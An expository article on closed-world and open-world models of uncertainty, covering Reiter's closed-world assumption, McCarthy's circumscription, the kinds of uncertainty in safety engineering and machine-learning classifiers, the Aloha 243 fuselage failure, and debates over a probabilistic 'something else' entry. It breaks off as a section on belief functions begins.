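# Closed-world and open-world models of uncertainty in safety engineering and machine learning

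## What closed and open models are

A model of uncertainty lists what might happen, and often how likely each possibility is. A closed model assumes this list is complete, while an open model allows for relevant possibilities missing from it. The names come from 1970s database research, where people had to decide what a computer should conclude from a missing entry. The same choice comes up whenever someone reasons from a list. Engineers face it when they add up the probabilities of the accidents they have thought of, as do designers of machine learning systems when they build a classifier that must give every picture one of a fixed set of labels.

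A hospital chart's allergy box might list only "penicillin". A nurse who reads the box as closed treats the list as complete and concludes that latex gloves and aspirin are safe for this patient. A nurse who reads it as open concludes only that the patient is allergic to penicillin, and asks about other allergies. Which reading is sensible depends on who filled in the box and how. If a specialist tested the patient against a standard panel, something close to the closed reading is justified, at least for the substances on the panel. It isn't justified if a receptionist filled in the box after asking one hurried question.

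An engineer who assesses a cooling-water pump works from a similar list. Suppose it has three entries: the seal leaks, the bearing seizes, and the motor burns out. Each is a failure mode, a way in which a component or system can fail. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a hot machine with no cooling water. The US military's system safety standard counts "real or potential" conditions as hazards, as quoted in slides archived by NDIA, an American defence industry association. Nobody can therefore complete a list of hazards just by inspecting the machine as it stands today. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The engineer's list has no entry for a plastic bag blocking the pump's intake, so any risk figure or safety case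 based on the list omits that possibility too.

### A flight timetable read two ways

The exact form of the closed-world assumption comes from Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia. In *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), he imagined an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If someone searches it for an entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse and finds none, they conclude that the flight does not connect them.

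That step is not valid in ordinary logic. A list of existing flights does not prove that an unlisted flight doesn't exist, so a reader who accepts only what the entries prove has to answer "unknown". This is the open-world reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the example of a travel agent who looks up the best way from Oshkosh to Minsk and tells the client that there are no direct flights. The agent does not know this in a strong sense of the word, but has tacitly assumed that the database is complete.

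Reiter's definition makes the tacit step explicit. Write *D* for the database, and call a statement elementary if it only relates named things to one another, with no "or" or "not" in it ("flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse"). The closed-world assumption adds to *D* the denial of every elementary statement *F* that *D* does not prove:

$$D_{\text{closed}} = D \cup \{\neg F : D \nvdash F\}$$

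A fact counts as true if it can be proved from the database, even if no table lists it. One of Reiter's examples is an inventory with the rule that whoever supplies a part also supplies its subparts. A supplier listed for a part then counts as supplying its subparts too, even if nobody entered those facts.

He shows the difference between the readings with four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C) and a table of who teaches whom. Teacher a has students A and B, teacher b has B, teacher c has C, and d has no entry. If someone asks who does not teach B, the answer is c and d on the closed reading. On the open reading nobody can be named, because the table contains no negative facts. To get c and d on the open reading, someone would have to list all eight pairs in which a teacher does not teach a student, as well as the four in which one does. Negative facts outnumber positive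 ones by far more than that in realistic databases, and people adopt the closed reading to avoid writing them all out.

Reiter warns that the convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain", and that anyone unsure whether a teaches C must not use it. He thought that most applications meet this condition. That is plausible for an airline's own flights, since the airline decides which flights exist, partly by listing them. It is less plausible for the ways a pump can fail, which nobody decides.

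The closed-world assumption can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose a maintenance log contains only the statement "valve 1 is stuck or valve 2 is stuck." The log does not prove that valve 1 is stuck, so the assumption adds that it is not, and it does the same for valve 2. Together, these additions contradict the log. Reiter gives this case in symbols and proves that such a contradiction cannot arise in a consistent database of "Horn" clauses, which are roughly plain facts and if-then rules without an either-or in the conclusion. But engineers often know that one of two parts has failed without knowing which.

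Tomasz Imielinski (1999), reviewing Reiter's paper, described the closed and open readings as equally reasonable interpretations of the same database. That seems right, and it makes being open or closed a property of a model and its use, not of the world. For example, a passenger who wants a scheduled seat to Toulouse can treat a flight timetable as closed, but an air traffic controller who wants to know whether any aircraft will cross a stretch of sky cannot, because cargo, charter and private flights need not appear in it.

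### A pump with three failure modes

A probability model also starts from a list, called the sample space, of mutually exclusive outcomes. The modeller divides a total probability of 1 among them. If the listed outcomes use up the whole total, any outcome outside the list has a probability of zero.

The figures below are invented and cover one year for the pump described above. For simplicity, at most one thing goes wrong in that year. The right-hand column sets aside some probability for causes the engineer has not listed.

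| Outcome over one year | Closed model | With 0.02 set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Runs all year | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Seal leaks | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Bearing seizes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Motor burns out | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Something else stops it | no entry | 0.02 |

In the closed model, the pump fails with probability 0.04. If unlisted causes stop 2 pumps in 100, the true probability is 0.06, which is 50% higher. The closed column includes the missing 0.02 in its top row, "runs all year", because the engineer calculated that figure by subtracting the probabilities of the known failures from 1, which counts every unknown failure as a success.

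The closed model does more harm after a failure. Suppose the pump stops, and a technician finds the seal and the bearing intact. In the closed model only the motor remains, with probability 0.01/0.01 = 1, so the technician should order a new motor, even though the actual cause is a plastic bag in the intake. If the model sets aside 0.02 for unlisted causes, the motor gets 0.01/0.03, or one third, and "something else" gets two thirds. If the technician then tests the motor and finds it sound, the closed calculation becomes 0/0 and gives no answer. More evidence of the same sort can't raise the probability of an unlisted cause, because Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, multiplies the starting probability by a factor, and here the starting probability is zero.

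More accurate records will correct a wrong number in one of the rows, such as a seal leak rate of 2 pumps in 100 when the true rate is 3, but they will not reveal a missing fourth cause if every stoppage is sorted under the same three headings.

The 0.02 in this example has no basis. Statisticians call such an extra row a catch-all, and whether anyone can defend a number for it is disputed. One way to avoid the problem is to make the list coarser. "Runs" and "stops" cover every case by logic alone, including plastic bags, and an owner with records of several hundred similar pumps can estimate the chance of stopping without knowing why any of them stopped. But the owner can't tell from a two-row list what to fix.

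### The rowboat

Even after we add the blocked intake and whatever else comes to mind, the list can still be incomplete. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, met this difficulty when he tried to write common sense down as sentences of logic. His example in *Circumscription* (1980) is the rule that a person can use a rowboat to cross a river. The rule holds only if the oars and rowlocks are there, are unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements not yet stated". McCarthy calls this the qualification problem.

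His comic version uses the old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two. A dunce proposes to walk upstream and use a bridge. If bridges are ruled out, he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When he is shown the intended solution, he objects that the boat may leak, or that a sea monster may swallow it. The puzzle mentions none of these possibilities, but its text doesn't exclude them, and nobody can solve it as long as the dunce refuses to read it as closed. Openness therefore has a drawback too, and McCarthy wanted to state closed reasoning properly rather than get rid of it.

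His proposal, circumscription, is a rule for jumping to a conclusion. One assumes that nothing prevents the use of the boat except what the available facts force one to accept. If the facts imply no obstacle, such as a missing oar, one concludes that the boat is usable. The conclusion is only as good as the collection of facts, and a new fact can overturn it, whereas a proof in ordinary logic survives any addition to its premises. For example, the conclusion that there is no bridge has to be dropped once someone mentions one. McCarthy therefore treats circumscription as a rule of inference in a puzzle, because everyone accepts the convention that nothing exists beyond what the text implies. On a real riverbank it yields a hypothesis, and a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on it.

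Circumscription also avoids the contradiction in the stuck-valve example, but in a way that should make a safety engineer uneasy. McCarthy works through an either-or statement of the same form using toy blocks. Applied to the valves, his reasoning concludes that exactly one is stuck. Circumscription assumes as few faults as the facts allow, so it rules out the case in which both valves are stuck.

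McCarthy considered the reply that one should give bridges and sea monsters small probabilities. He objected that people settle on the normal reading of a problem before such things occur to them, and so never put them into the sample space. This is convincing as an observation about how people think, but it leaves open whether a careful analyst, working slowly and with help, could do better.

David Chapman, who writes about the limits of formal reasoning on his website Meaningness, thinks no analyst could anticipate every obstacle. He adds to McCarthy's obstacles a locked boat, whitewater above a waterfall, hippos, and a border patrol with orders to shoot. A traveller might anticipate these and assign them probabilities, but would not anticipate someone filling the boat with electric eels. Chapman concludes that unknown obstacles cannot be enumerated, so no method of inference about everyday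 things can be guaranteed to be correct.

In *The probability of green cheese*, Chapman tries assigning probabilities, perhaps 0.01 for a missing oar, 0.001 for a broken arm, and so on through eels and space aliens. He argues that the sum will pass 1 if the list keeps going and will be too low if it stops early. The first claim is weak, as his own footnote partly admits, because the later probabilities could shrink fast enough to keep the sum below 1 forever, though he finds such numbers artificial. The second claim holds up, and the top row of the pump example shows the same problem. Chapman calls stopping and proceeding as if the list were complete a closed-world idealization. He notes that in statistics this is called a small-world idealization, a term he credits to Leonard Savage, one of the founders of statistical theory.

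The title comes from a thought experiment. An astronomer points a spectrometer at a small crater on the Moon, and software that compares the light with a database of known materials reports green cheese, with probability 0.9837. No sensible astronomer would believe this, because a crumb from a cleaner's sandwich on the lens is more likely, and a colleague's April Fools' joke is more likely still. The 0.9837 may be a good calculation of which material in the database fits best, but it assumes that the light came from the crater and that nobody tampered with the software, and the figure doesn't show those assumptions.

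### How closed reasoning succeeds anyway

Chapman gives three reasons why people manage to cross rivers and most pumps run. People idealise, meaning they pretend to know all the relevant factors, and this often works. They also change the world so that it fits the model better, and they check the results against reality.

The engineer idealised the pump by listing only three failure modes. That is probably fine for a garden pump, because an unlisted failure would only mean a dry flowerbed and a trip to the shop.

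Changing the world to fit the model is less obvious, but it makes up a good deal of engineering. Chapman's examples in *meta rational maxims* include buying a chemical at 99.99% purity instead of 99.44%, and putting up fences to keep tumbleweeds from bumping into a gravitational-wave detector. Similarly, the pump's owner can fit a strainer over the intake. The model still lists the same three failure modes, but the list is now closer to complete because the pump's surroundings have changed.

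Elsewhere on Meaningness, Chapman uses an amplifier as an example. Within a certain range of input voltages, its output follows a straight line almost exactly because people designed and manufactured it to do so, and an engineer can say how large the error might be. Outside that range the curve bends, and if the voltage goes far enough, components melt and the error has no limit. Even inside the range, the linear model depends on background conditions that nobody has written down in full. For example, cosmic rays disturb transistors often enough that computer designers have to plan for it, even though transistors are among the most carefully standardised objects ever made.

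Checking against reality doesn't require a list of causes. A flow meter downstream of the pump shows that the water has stopped, whether the reason is a worn bearing or a plastic bag. The check is even easier on the riverbank, where the traveller walks up and looks at the boat. Chapman admits that dealing with trouble when it comes can leave people with no good way out, and that working things out beforehand is most useful where such mistakes are serious or likely. A pump that cools a chemical reactor is one such case. The flow meter is useful only if the reactor can still be shut down safely in the minutes after the reading drops to zero.

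## Chance, imprecise knowledge and missing possibilities

An engineer can be uncertain about a cooling-water pump in several ways. She may know that 2 seals in 100 leak each year but not whether this pump's seal will be one of them. She may doubt that figure because it comes from only a few dozen pumps. Or she may suspect that something other than the seal, bearing or motor can stop the pump.

Safety engineers distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is uncertainty that a model treats as chance. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as when a failure rate is known only imprecisely. Ontological uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the model leaves out something relevant.

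### Two planets, then three

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2020), Gansch and Adee explain the three terms with an imaginary universe that contains only two planets. Both worked at Bosch, the German car-parts maker, and wanted a vocabulary for what engineers don't know about automated cars.

Outside fields such as quantum physics, where only probabilistic models apply, the modeller chooses whether to represent something as chance. For example, an astronomer can model the planets with Newton's laws. Given the planets' positions and velocities, the equations determine every later position, so this model contains no chance. She can also observe the same planets for a long time and build a second model from how often each one appears in a given region of space. This model gives only a probability for where a planet is tonight, and the uncertainty that remains is aleatory.

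Now suppose the planets are lumpy instead of uniform. Newton's laws still hold, but a formula that treats each planet as a single point gives slightly wrong orbits. A better formula needs a map of the mass inside each planet, and perhaps nobody has one. The resulting uncertainty is epistemic. The model based on sightings has a similar gap, because frequencies from a limited number of sightings differ from the true ones, though each new sighting tends to narrow the difference. In both cases the astronomer knows what information she is missing.

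Then the planets start to move in ways that neither model predicted, because of a third planet that nobody had noticed. Gansch and Adee call uncertainty ontological when a model leaves out something relevant and the people who use it are completely unaware of the omission. To repair the models, someone has to add the third planet, because a more detailed map of the two known planets would still leave it out.

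Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty its correctness, and that a missing element causes more surprise when it shows up. This rule won't always distinguish the two. A small, distant third planet might disturb the orbits about as much as unevenly distributed mass in a known planet, and the astronomer could spend years revising her map of that mass before she suspected another planet. Gansch and Adee also suggest measuring surprise by conditional entropy, which here is the average uncertainty about the system that remains given the model. But calculating it requires probabilities for everything the system might do, including whatever the model leaves out.

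### A camera for cars and pedestrians

Gansch and Adee also put all three kinds of uncertainty into one small calculation, using illustrative figures. In their example, a learned classifier uses an automated car's camera to label the objects in front of the car. The developers built the classifier on the assumption that only cars and pedestrians would appear. Their safety analysis allows for other objects by adding a row called "unknown".

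| Actual object | Share of objects met | Camera reports "car" | Camera reports "pedestrian" | Car or pedestrian, undecided | Camera reports "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Pedestrian | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Unknown | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The shares in the second column represent aleatory uncertainty, since the analysts treat which object appears next as a matter of chance. The "undecided" column represents epistemic uncertainty. The analysts put probability there when they can't yet divide it between the two labels because they don't know exactly how well the classifier performs. The classifier itself never answers "undecided". The bottom row represents ontological uncertainty.

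Suppose the camera reports "none" when an object is in fact there. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the object is of an unknown kind:

$$P(\text{unknown} \mid \text{none}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.6 \times 0.045 + 0.3 \times 0.045 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.07}{0.1105} \approx 0.63$$

Unknown objects make up a tenth of the objects the car encounters but account for nearly two thirds of the camera's misses. An engineer who wants to reduce misses should therefore find out what the unknown objects are before improving the camera's recognition of cars.

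The bottom row of the printed figures adds up to 0.9, but it should add up to 1, as the other two rows do. If the missing 0.1 belongs under "none", the answer rises from 0.63 to 0.66 and the main result still holds. The error matters more if the 0.1 belongs under "pedestrian". About 1 in 28 "pedestrian" reports would then come from an unknown object, whereas the printed zero means that none do.

Without the bottom row, the shares of cars and pedestrians become two thirds and one third. The probability of an unknown object is then zero whatever the camera reports, for the same reason that the closed pump model could not identify a plastic bag as a cause. If the camera reports "none", the probability that it missed a car is two thirds, and the probability that it missed a pedestrian is one third.

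The closed model also predicts that the camera will report "none" for 4.5% of objects, while the true rate in this example is about 11%. An engineer who keeps count will notice the difference, but under her model it can only mean that the camera misses cars and pedestrians more often than she thought. She will probably raise the miss rate to 11% and order more training pictures of cars and pedestrians. Her model will then match the count of "none" reports but still leave out every other kind of object on the road.

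The extra row is part of the analysts' model and leaves the classifier's own list unchanged. It doesn't identify the unknown objects either, but it serves as a reminder to look for them and provides a number that the analysts can debate.

### Is it a separate kind?

Earlier writers mostly used two categories, aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Gansch and Adee add a third, ontological uncertainty, because they argue that missing possibilities need different remedies. Observing more cars and pedestrians reduces the epistemic uncertainty about the camera, but it does not add a class for horses. Adding one requires studying the roads where the car will drive and then extending the list of classes. Gansch and Adee also doubt that building tolerance into the car can do much about ontological uncertainty, because engineers can only build in what they know. They put more hope in observing cars in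 service and correcting the models afterwards.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead counts missing contributors to risk as a type of epistemic uncertainty, which it calls completeness uncertainty. *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) traces this scheme to two analysts, Vesely and Rasmuson, who in the 1980s divided epistemic uncertainty into model, parameter and completeness uncertainty. Completeness uncertainty is broader than the third planet example suggests, because it also covers contributors that analysts know about but have left out.

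Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, likewise treats detecting novel objects as a problem of epistemic uncertainty when he argues that nobody can prove a system safe in an open world. Yet his *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes a distinction close to Gansch and Adee's, between "known unknowns", which a computer can reason about explicitly, and "unknown unknowns", which its models don't capture.

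Imprecise knowledge and missing possibilities can share a heading because research can reduce both. If the developers never thought of horses, they lacked knowledge that they could have gained by visiting a country road. A separate heading may suggest that research cannot find missing possibilities, although people regularly find and list new failure modes.

Even uncertainty about unknown objects can be classed as chance. In *Distributional Uncertainty*, Williams considers a classifier that models only three of all possible classes. It will get every object of a fourth class wrong, however large the network is and however many images its developers train it on. Williams concludes that this uncertainty is aleatory for that classifier, because aleatory uncertainty is the part that more data cannot remove. If the developers widen the set of classes, for example by trying to model all possible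 ones, the same uncertainty becomes epistemic.

The horse has now appeared under all three headings, although nobody disagrees about what the camera will do when it meets one. Gansch and Adee classify uncertainty by its remedy, the NRC by whether the analysts lack knowledge, and Williams by whether more data would help a particular model with a fixed list. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith (2024) argues that machine learning researchers have long used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities at once. He proposes starting from a decision someone has to make, then asking separately how uncertain the model's predictions are, how far new data would reduce that uncertainty, and how well the predictions match what actually happens. The last question needs its own check because the closed camera model can be very confident in its predictions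 while a tenth of the objects on the road are missing from its list.

Gansch and Adee are right about the remedies, and the NRC's practice supports them, since it relies on safety margins where nobody has recognised the omission. But missing possibilities are still a lack of knowledge, so ontological uncertainty can be classed as a part of epistemic uncertainty that needs its own treatment. Using a single heading carries a practical risk. An analyst who reports that she has "quantified the epistemic uncertainty" has often put ranges around the failure rates of listed components, and a reader may think that the ranges also allow for unlisted components.

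Bensi and colleagues point out that some authors use "ontological uncertainty" for what engineers call aleatory uncertainty, so a reader who moves between fields can mistake a statement about chance for one about missing possibilities.

### Knightian uncertainty, rare events and changing frequencies

People often use "unknown unknown" even when no possibility is missing from the list. One example is Knightian uncertainty, named after the American economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 about uncertainties that nobody can reduce to a measurable probability. The term now usually means that a person knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Suppose a manufacturer makes the pump's seal from a new material. With no records, nobody can say how likely the seal is to leak, but the engineer can still assume the worst, put a tray under the pump and keep a spare seal. She can't prepare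 for a blocked intake this way if blockage has never occurred to her, because her worst case is only the worst of the cases she has listed. Some machine learning researchers also use "Knightian" for unlisted possibilities, which hides this difference.

Rare events are easy to confuse with events missing from a model because both come as a surprise. A broken engine blade flying through an aircraft's fuselage is a rare event that engineers did list. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) recounts that Boeing's engineers expected such a blade to cause the worst ruptures of the 737's fuselage. They estimated the damage, designed the skin to survive it, and tested a pressurised section by driving two 15-inch blades through it. They may have had little data on how often blades escape, but that is epistemic uncertainty about a quantity they had already identified.

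The frequency of a listed event can also change. Floods and high winds have long been on the list of hazards for nuclear plants. Bensi and colleagues note that climate change may alter how often they occur, and that changes in land use upstream affect how high a flood rises. An analyst who relies on old records will then get the rate wrong, even though the event is on the list. The camera has the same problem if the car moves from a motorway to a street full of pedestrians, and a new count of cars and pedestrians will correct it.

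A change of place can bring in new things as well as new frequencies, though. *Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes engineers who trained a self-driving car in San Francisco and plan to use it in Boston. They can manage the change in weather fairly easily if they think of it beforehand. If the training data included rain, more rain in Boston is only a change of frequency. But a snowbank is a new kind of object if the data contained no snow, and engineers who only count the old categories again will not find it.

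### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988 a Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands when about 18 feet of its upper cabin skin tore away. The decompression swept a flight attendant overboard and seriously injured eight other people, but the pilots landed the plane. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1989) gave the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect fatigue damage and "disbonding", the separation of glued skin sheets.

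Metal fatigue was a well-known hazard in 1988, and Boeing had prepared for it, according to Downer, a sociologist who studies engineering knowledge. The fuselage skin consisted of small panels, 10 inches by 10, with "tear straps" around them to redirect a crack, so that a rupture would open one panel like a flap and let the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Boeing also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of cycles in its design-life goal, and found no major cracks.

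Engineers already had a name, multiple site damage, for the tiny cracks around many fastener holes that destroyed the aircraft. Neither Boeing nor the airlines thought such damage especially dangerous, because they believed that no crack of this kind could grow from an invisible size to 40 inches between two inspections. On flight 243, many small cracks along a row of rivets abruptly joined into one that was too long for the tear straps to stop, so no single crack had to grow to 40 inches.

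*Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a paper in NASA's archive, supports the view that this damage was missing from the list. It attributes the failure of the 40-inch limit to multiple-site damage, which "was not originally taken into account" in the design. Boeing's blade test also fits this view. The engineers had assumed that no rupture could be larger than the largest one from the causes they had considered.

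The evidence that people had listed the damage but misjudged it comes largely from the investigation. According to *B732, en-route, Maui Hawaii, 1988*, a summary that quotes the official report, the NTSB believed that Aloha Airlines had sufficient information about problems with the lap joints, the seams where skin sheets overlap. On this view, the airline knew where to look but didn't look well enough. The NTSB also criticised the airline's managers and the Federal Aviation Administration, which was supposed to oversee the maintenance programme. Downer replies that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, that Aloha said it had complied with the regulator's requirements, and that few if any sanctions followed.

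Both descriptions are partly right, because they concern different lists. The airline's inspectors needed a list of places to check, and the lap joints seem to have been on it. Boeing's designers needed a list of the ways a crack could get past the tear straps, and small cracks joining along a row of rivets was not on it. Whether a possibility counts as listed also depends on how specifically it is described. "Fatigue" and "multiple site damage" were listed, but "multiple site damage that joins up faster than anyone can inspect for it" was not. People can nearly always make an accident seem foreseeable by choosing a broad enough heading, or unforeseeable by adding enough detail. A fairer test is whether the entry would have led anyone to prevent the accident. By that test the designers' list had a gap, while the airline's failure looks more like poor execution.

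Boeing's fatigue test could not reveal the gap, because the engineers had designed the test around their belief that the number of pressurisation cycles determined a fuselage's life. They varied the cycles and used a new, properly glued section in a dry laboratory. Flight 243's aircraft dated from 1969 and had spent years in Hawaii's warm, salty air, and its glue had failed, letting salt water get between the sheets. Boeing later tested an old fuselage, but it was properly glued and had not been flying in Hawaii.

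Downer uses the case to define an "epistemic accident" as one that happens because an engineering assumption turns out to be false, even though people had good reasons to hold it. Despite the name, the category doesn't match epistemic uncertainty as defined above. The false assumption may be about how fast a listed kind of crack grows, or that no other kind of crack matters.

He contrasts such accidents with the "normal accidents" of the sociologist Charles Perrow, in which several small and familiar faults combine in a way nobody foresaw. Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where valves stuck and a tag hid a warning light. Engineers already knew that valves stick. Even if a list of single faults had been complete, any list of accident sequences would still have omitted the dangerous combination.

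Downer claims that epistemic accidents are unavoidable, since engineers have to build on theories and tests that may be wrong. This is persuasive as a claim about engineering in general, but flight 243 is a weaker example than he suggests. Grounding an aircraft with a failing seam did not require predicting how the cracks would join up. A precaution can prevent an accident even when nobody could have foreseen its details. Downer does not excuse every failure this way. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he attributes the loss of a panel from a 737 MAX 9 over Oregon in January 2024 to a simple and preventable manufacturing or maintenance error.

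Downer observes that epistemic accidents tend to repeat. The exact combination of faults at Three Mile Island might never occur again, but every aircraft built on the same false assumption is exposed to the same failure. After flight 243, engineers changed how they maintained ageing fuselages, and Downer reports no similar accident since. They could do this because the pilots had landed the damaged aircraft, so it could be examined. When a de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, broke up over the sea in 1954, investigators could not work out why. They traced the cause to cracks at the corners of the square windows only after a second crash later that year.

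## Whether probability can represent what is not listed

The pump and camera tables each had an extra row for whatever the engineers had not listed. If an engineer can open any model by adding such a row, the difference between closed and open models may seem trivial. Leonard Savage defended this view in a 1962 discussion among statisticians, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2014).

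### Adding "something else"

Savage argues that any list of rival explanations becomes exhaustive once someone adds "something else", since the true explanation is either on the original list or not. He then assumes that a person can give this entry a probability, as with any other statement. If so, an open model is a closed model with one more entry, and ordinary probability theory applies to it.

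He illustrated this with the question "What is the melting point of californium?", a radioactive metal. Even a list of every possible temperature would leave out the possibilities that californium turns into gas without melting or softens gradually, as glass does. Savage agreed that a rigid list could make a scientist overlook such possibilities, and he thought the extra entry would prevent this. Risk analysts do something similar when they add an "unknown causes" branch to a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes.

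The British statistician George Barnard replied by asking how likely a penny is to come up heads if "something else" is true. The probability is one half if the penny is fair and 1 if it has two heads, but "something else" doesn't determine a probability. Bayes' rule requires one, because it multiplies each explanation's starting probability, or prior, by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true. Savage admitted that the likelihood of "something else" would be "particularly vague", but he still thought the method workable for anyone who could believe in good faith that such an explanation was improbable.

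The philosopher Wesley Salmon argues in *The Appraisal of Theories* (1990) that working out a likelihood for the catch-all, a name he credits to Abner Shimony, would require predicting the future history of science. He calls the problem "utterly intractable". Shimony wanted scientists to keep an open mind, and he argues in *Vindication* that any seriously proposed hypothesis should start with a high enough probability to have a chance of winning. But according to Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a number.

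The earlier examples avoided this difficulty. When the technician found the seal and bearing intact, "something else" had an obvious likelihood of 1, because a cause other than those two leaves both intact. In the camera example, Gansch and Adee simply made up the likelihoods for unknown objects. Most evidence is less convenient. Suppose another pump has stopped, and the technician gives a leaking seal a probability of 0.6, a seized bearing 0.3 and something else 0.1. She then finds grit in the outlet pipe. Records show grit after 1 in 100 seal leaks and 2 in 100 bearing failures. If *x* is the probability of grit given some other cause, Bayes' rule gives

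$$P(\text{other} \mid \text{grit}) = \frac{0.1x}{0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.02 + 0.1x} = \frac{0.1x}{0.012 + 0.1x}$$

Nobody knows *x*, because grit is almost certain if the unlisted cause is a burst filter upstream but very unlikely if it is a lightning strike. The table shows the results for four values of *x*, rounded to two decimal places.

| Assumed value of *x* | Seal | Bearing | Something else |
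|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.89 |

So the technician's 0.1 can become anything from 0 to about 0.89, and she can't tell from the evidence whether to raise or lower it.

Savage's condition that "something else" be improbable does help. If the technician had given "something else" a prior probability of 0.001 and kept the seal twice as likely as the bearing, the probability of "something else" after the grit was found could not exceed about 0.07. This limit is low only because the listed causes explain the grit fairly well. If the grit had been a one-in-a-million event under both of them, the limit would be about 0.999. A small prior therefore keeps the catch-all improbable after ordinary evidence, but may not after evidence that is extremely improbable under every listed cause. Barnard made a related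 point when Dennis Lindley, another statistician in the discussion, wrote ε for the catch-all's probability. He said that "Choice of letter has an emotional significance," since mathematicians use ε for tiny quantities and this probability could be anything up to 1.

An engineer can still use the range from 0 to 0.89. If it takes ten minutes to look into the intake, she should look, because what she knows doesn't rule out a substantial chance of an unlisted cause. Some theories of uncertainty, such as infra-Bayesianism, build on this idea by using sets of probability distributions instead of a single one. But a range this wide can't support a claim that unlisted causes account for less than 1% of stoppages.

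### Comparing only the listed explanations

Lindley thought that Barnard's point was a distraction. He said that a probability always depends on assumptions, and that the assumption here is that nobody comes up with a new hypothesis. If someone does, "of course we bring it in."

The table supports him on one point. The seal and the bearing are equally probable in every row. Before the technician found the grit, the seal was twice as likely as the bearing, and the grit cancelled that advantage whatever *x* is. Salmon recommends relying on such comparisons. If *A* and *B* are two listed explanations and *E* is the evidence, dividing Bayes' rule for *A* by Bayes' rule for *B* removes the catch-all entirely:

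$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)\,P(E \mid A)}{P(B)\,P(E \mid B)} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.01}{0.3 \times 0.02} = 1$$

However, comparing two explanations cannot show whether either is any good. In Salmon's own astronomical example, Galileo saw Venus go through phases like the Moon's, which were certain on Copernicus's theory and impossible on Ptolemy's. Someone who listed only those two theories would have become certain of Copernicus's. But Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, predicted the same phases. Barnard said more generally that no one can work out from likelihoods what odds to give on one hypothesis "against the rest of the universe". In the same discussion, Egon Pearson suspected that people start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional but forget it by the time they reach the answer.

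Wenmackers and Romeijn try to make this conditional approach rigorous. They keep the catch-all in the model but leave its prior and likelihood as unknowns, so only the ratios between the probabilities of listed hypotheses have numerical values. In their example, a food inspector uses test strips to look for *Salmonella* in a restaurant's dishes. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and 20% if it doesn't. She tests five dishes, and all five strips are positive. The probability of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, for a careless one. If she initially thought the two equally probable, she should now think the careless kitchen more than three million times as probable as the careful one.

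Both likelihoods are tiny, though, so she wonders whether the strips were contaminated. If they were, five positives were certain. She takes this hypothesis out of the catch-all and gives it the same prior as the other two, which makes it 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen. The ratio between the two original hypotheses is still three million to one, but she can no longer infer much about the kitchen from it, because contaminated strips would have come up positive in either kind of kitchen.

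Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their method gives only conditional beliefs and that their model does not cover the decision to look for a new hypothesis. The inspector can take the tiny likelihoods as a hint that a hypothesis is missing, but not as proof, because any particular sequence of a hundred tosses of a fair coin also has a tiny likelihood. She has to judge for herself whether the result is strange enough to doubt the strips.

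Taking new hypotheses out of the catch-all too freely is also risky. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the scheme does not guarantee, as ordinary Bayesian updating does, that predictions will eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis once it is on the list. The guarantee fails because people can keep adding false hypotheses tailored to past data. The paper's solution is to give a new hypothesis no credit for evidence obtained before it was proposed. Under this rule, the five positive strips would not favour contamination, and the inspector would need a new test, such as dipping a fresh strip in clean water. Testing new hypotheses against new evidence also seems sensible for accident investigators, since they can nearly always think of a cause that fits the wreckage.

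### Belief functions

The technician had to put a number on each single cause. Belief functions let people give part of their belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among the members. The American statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the theory, which is usually called Dempster-Shafer theory. Philippe Smets, a Belgian researcher who built his own version, the transferable belief model, explains the idea with a murder case in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (2000).

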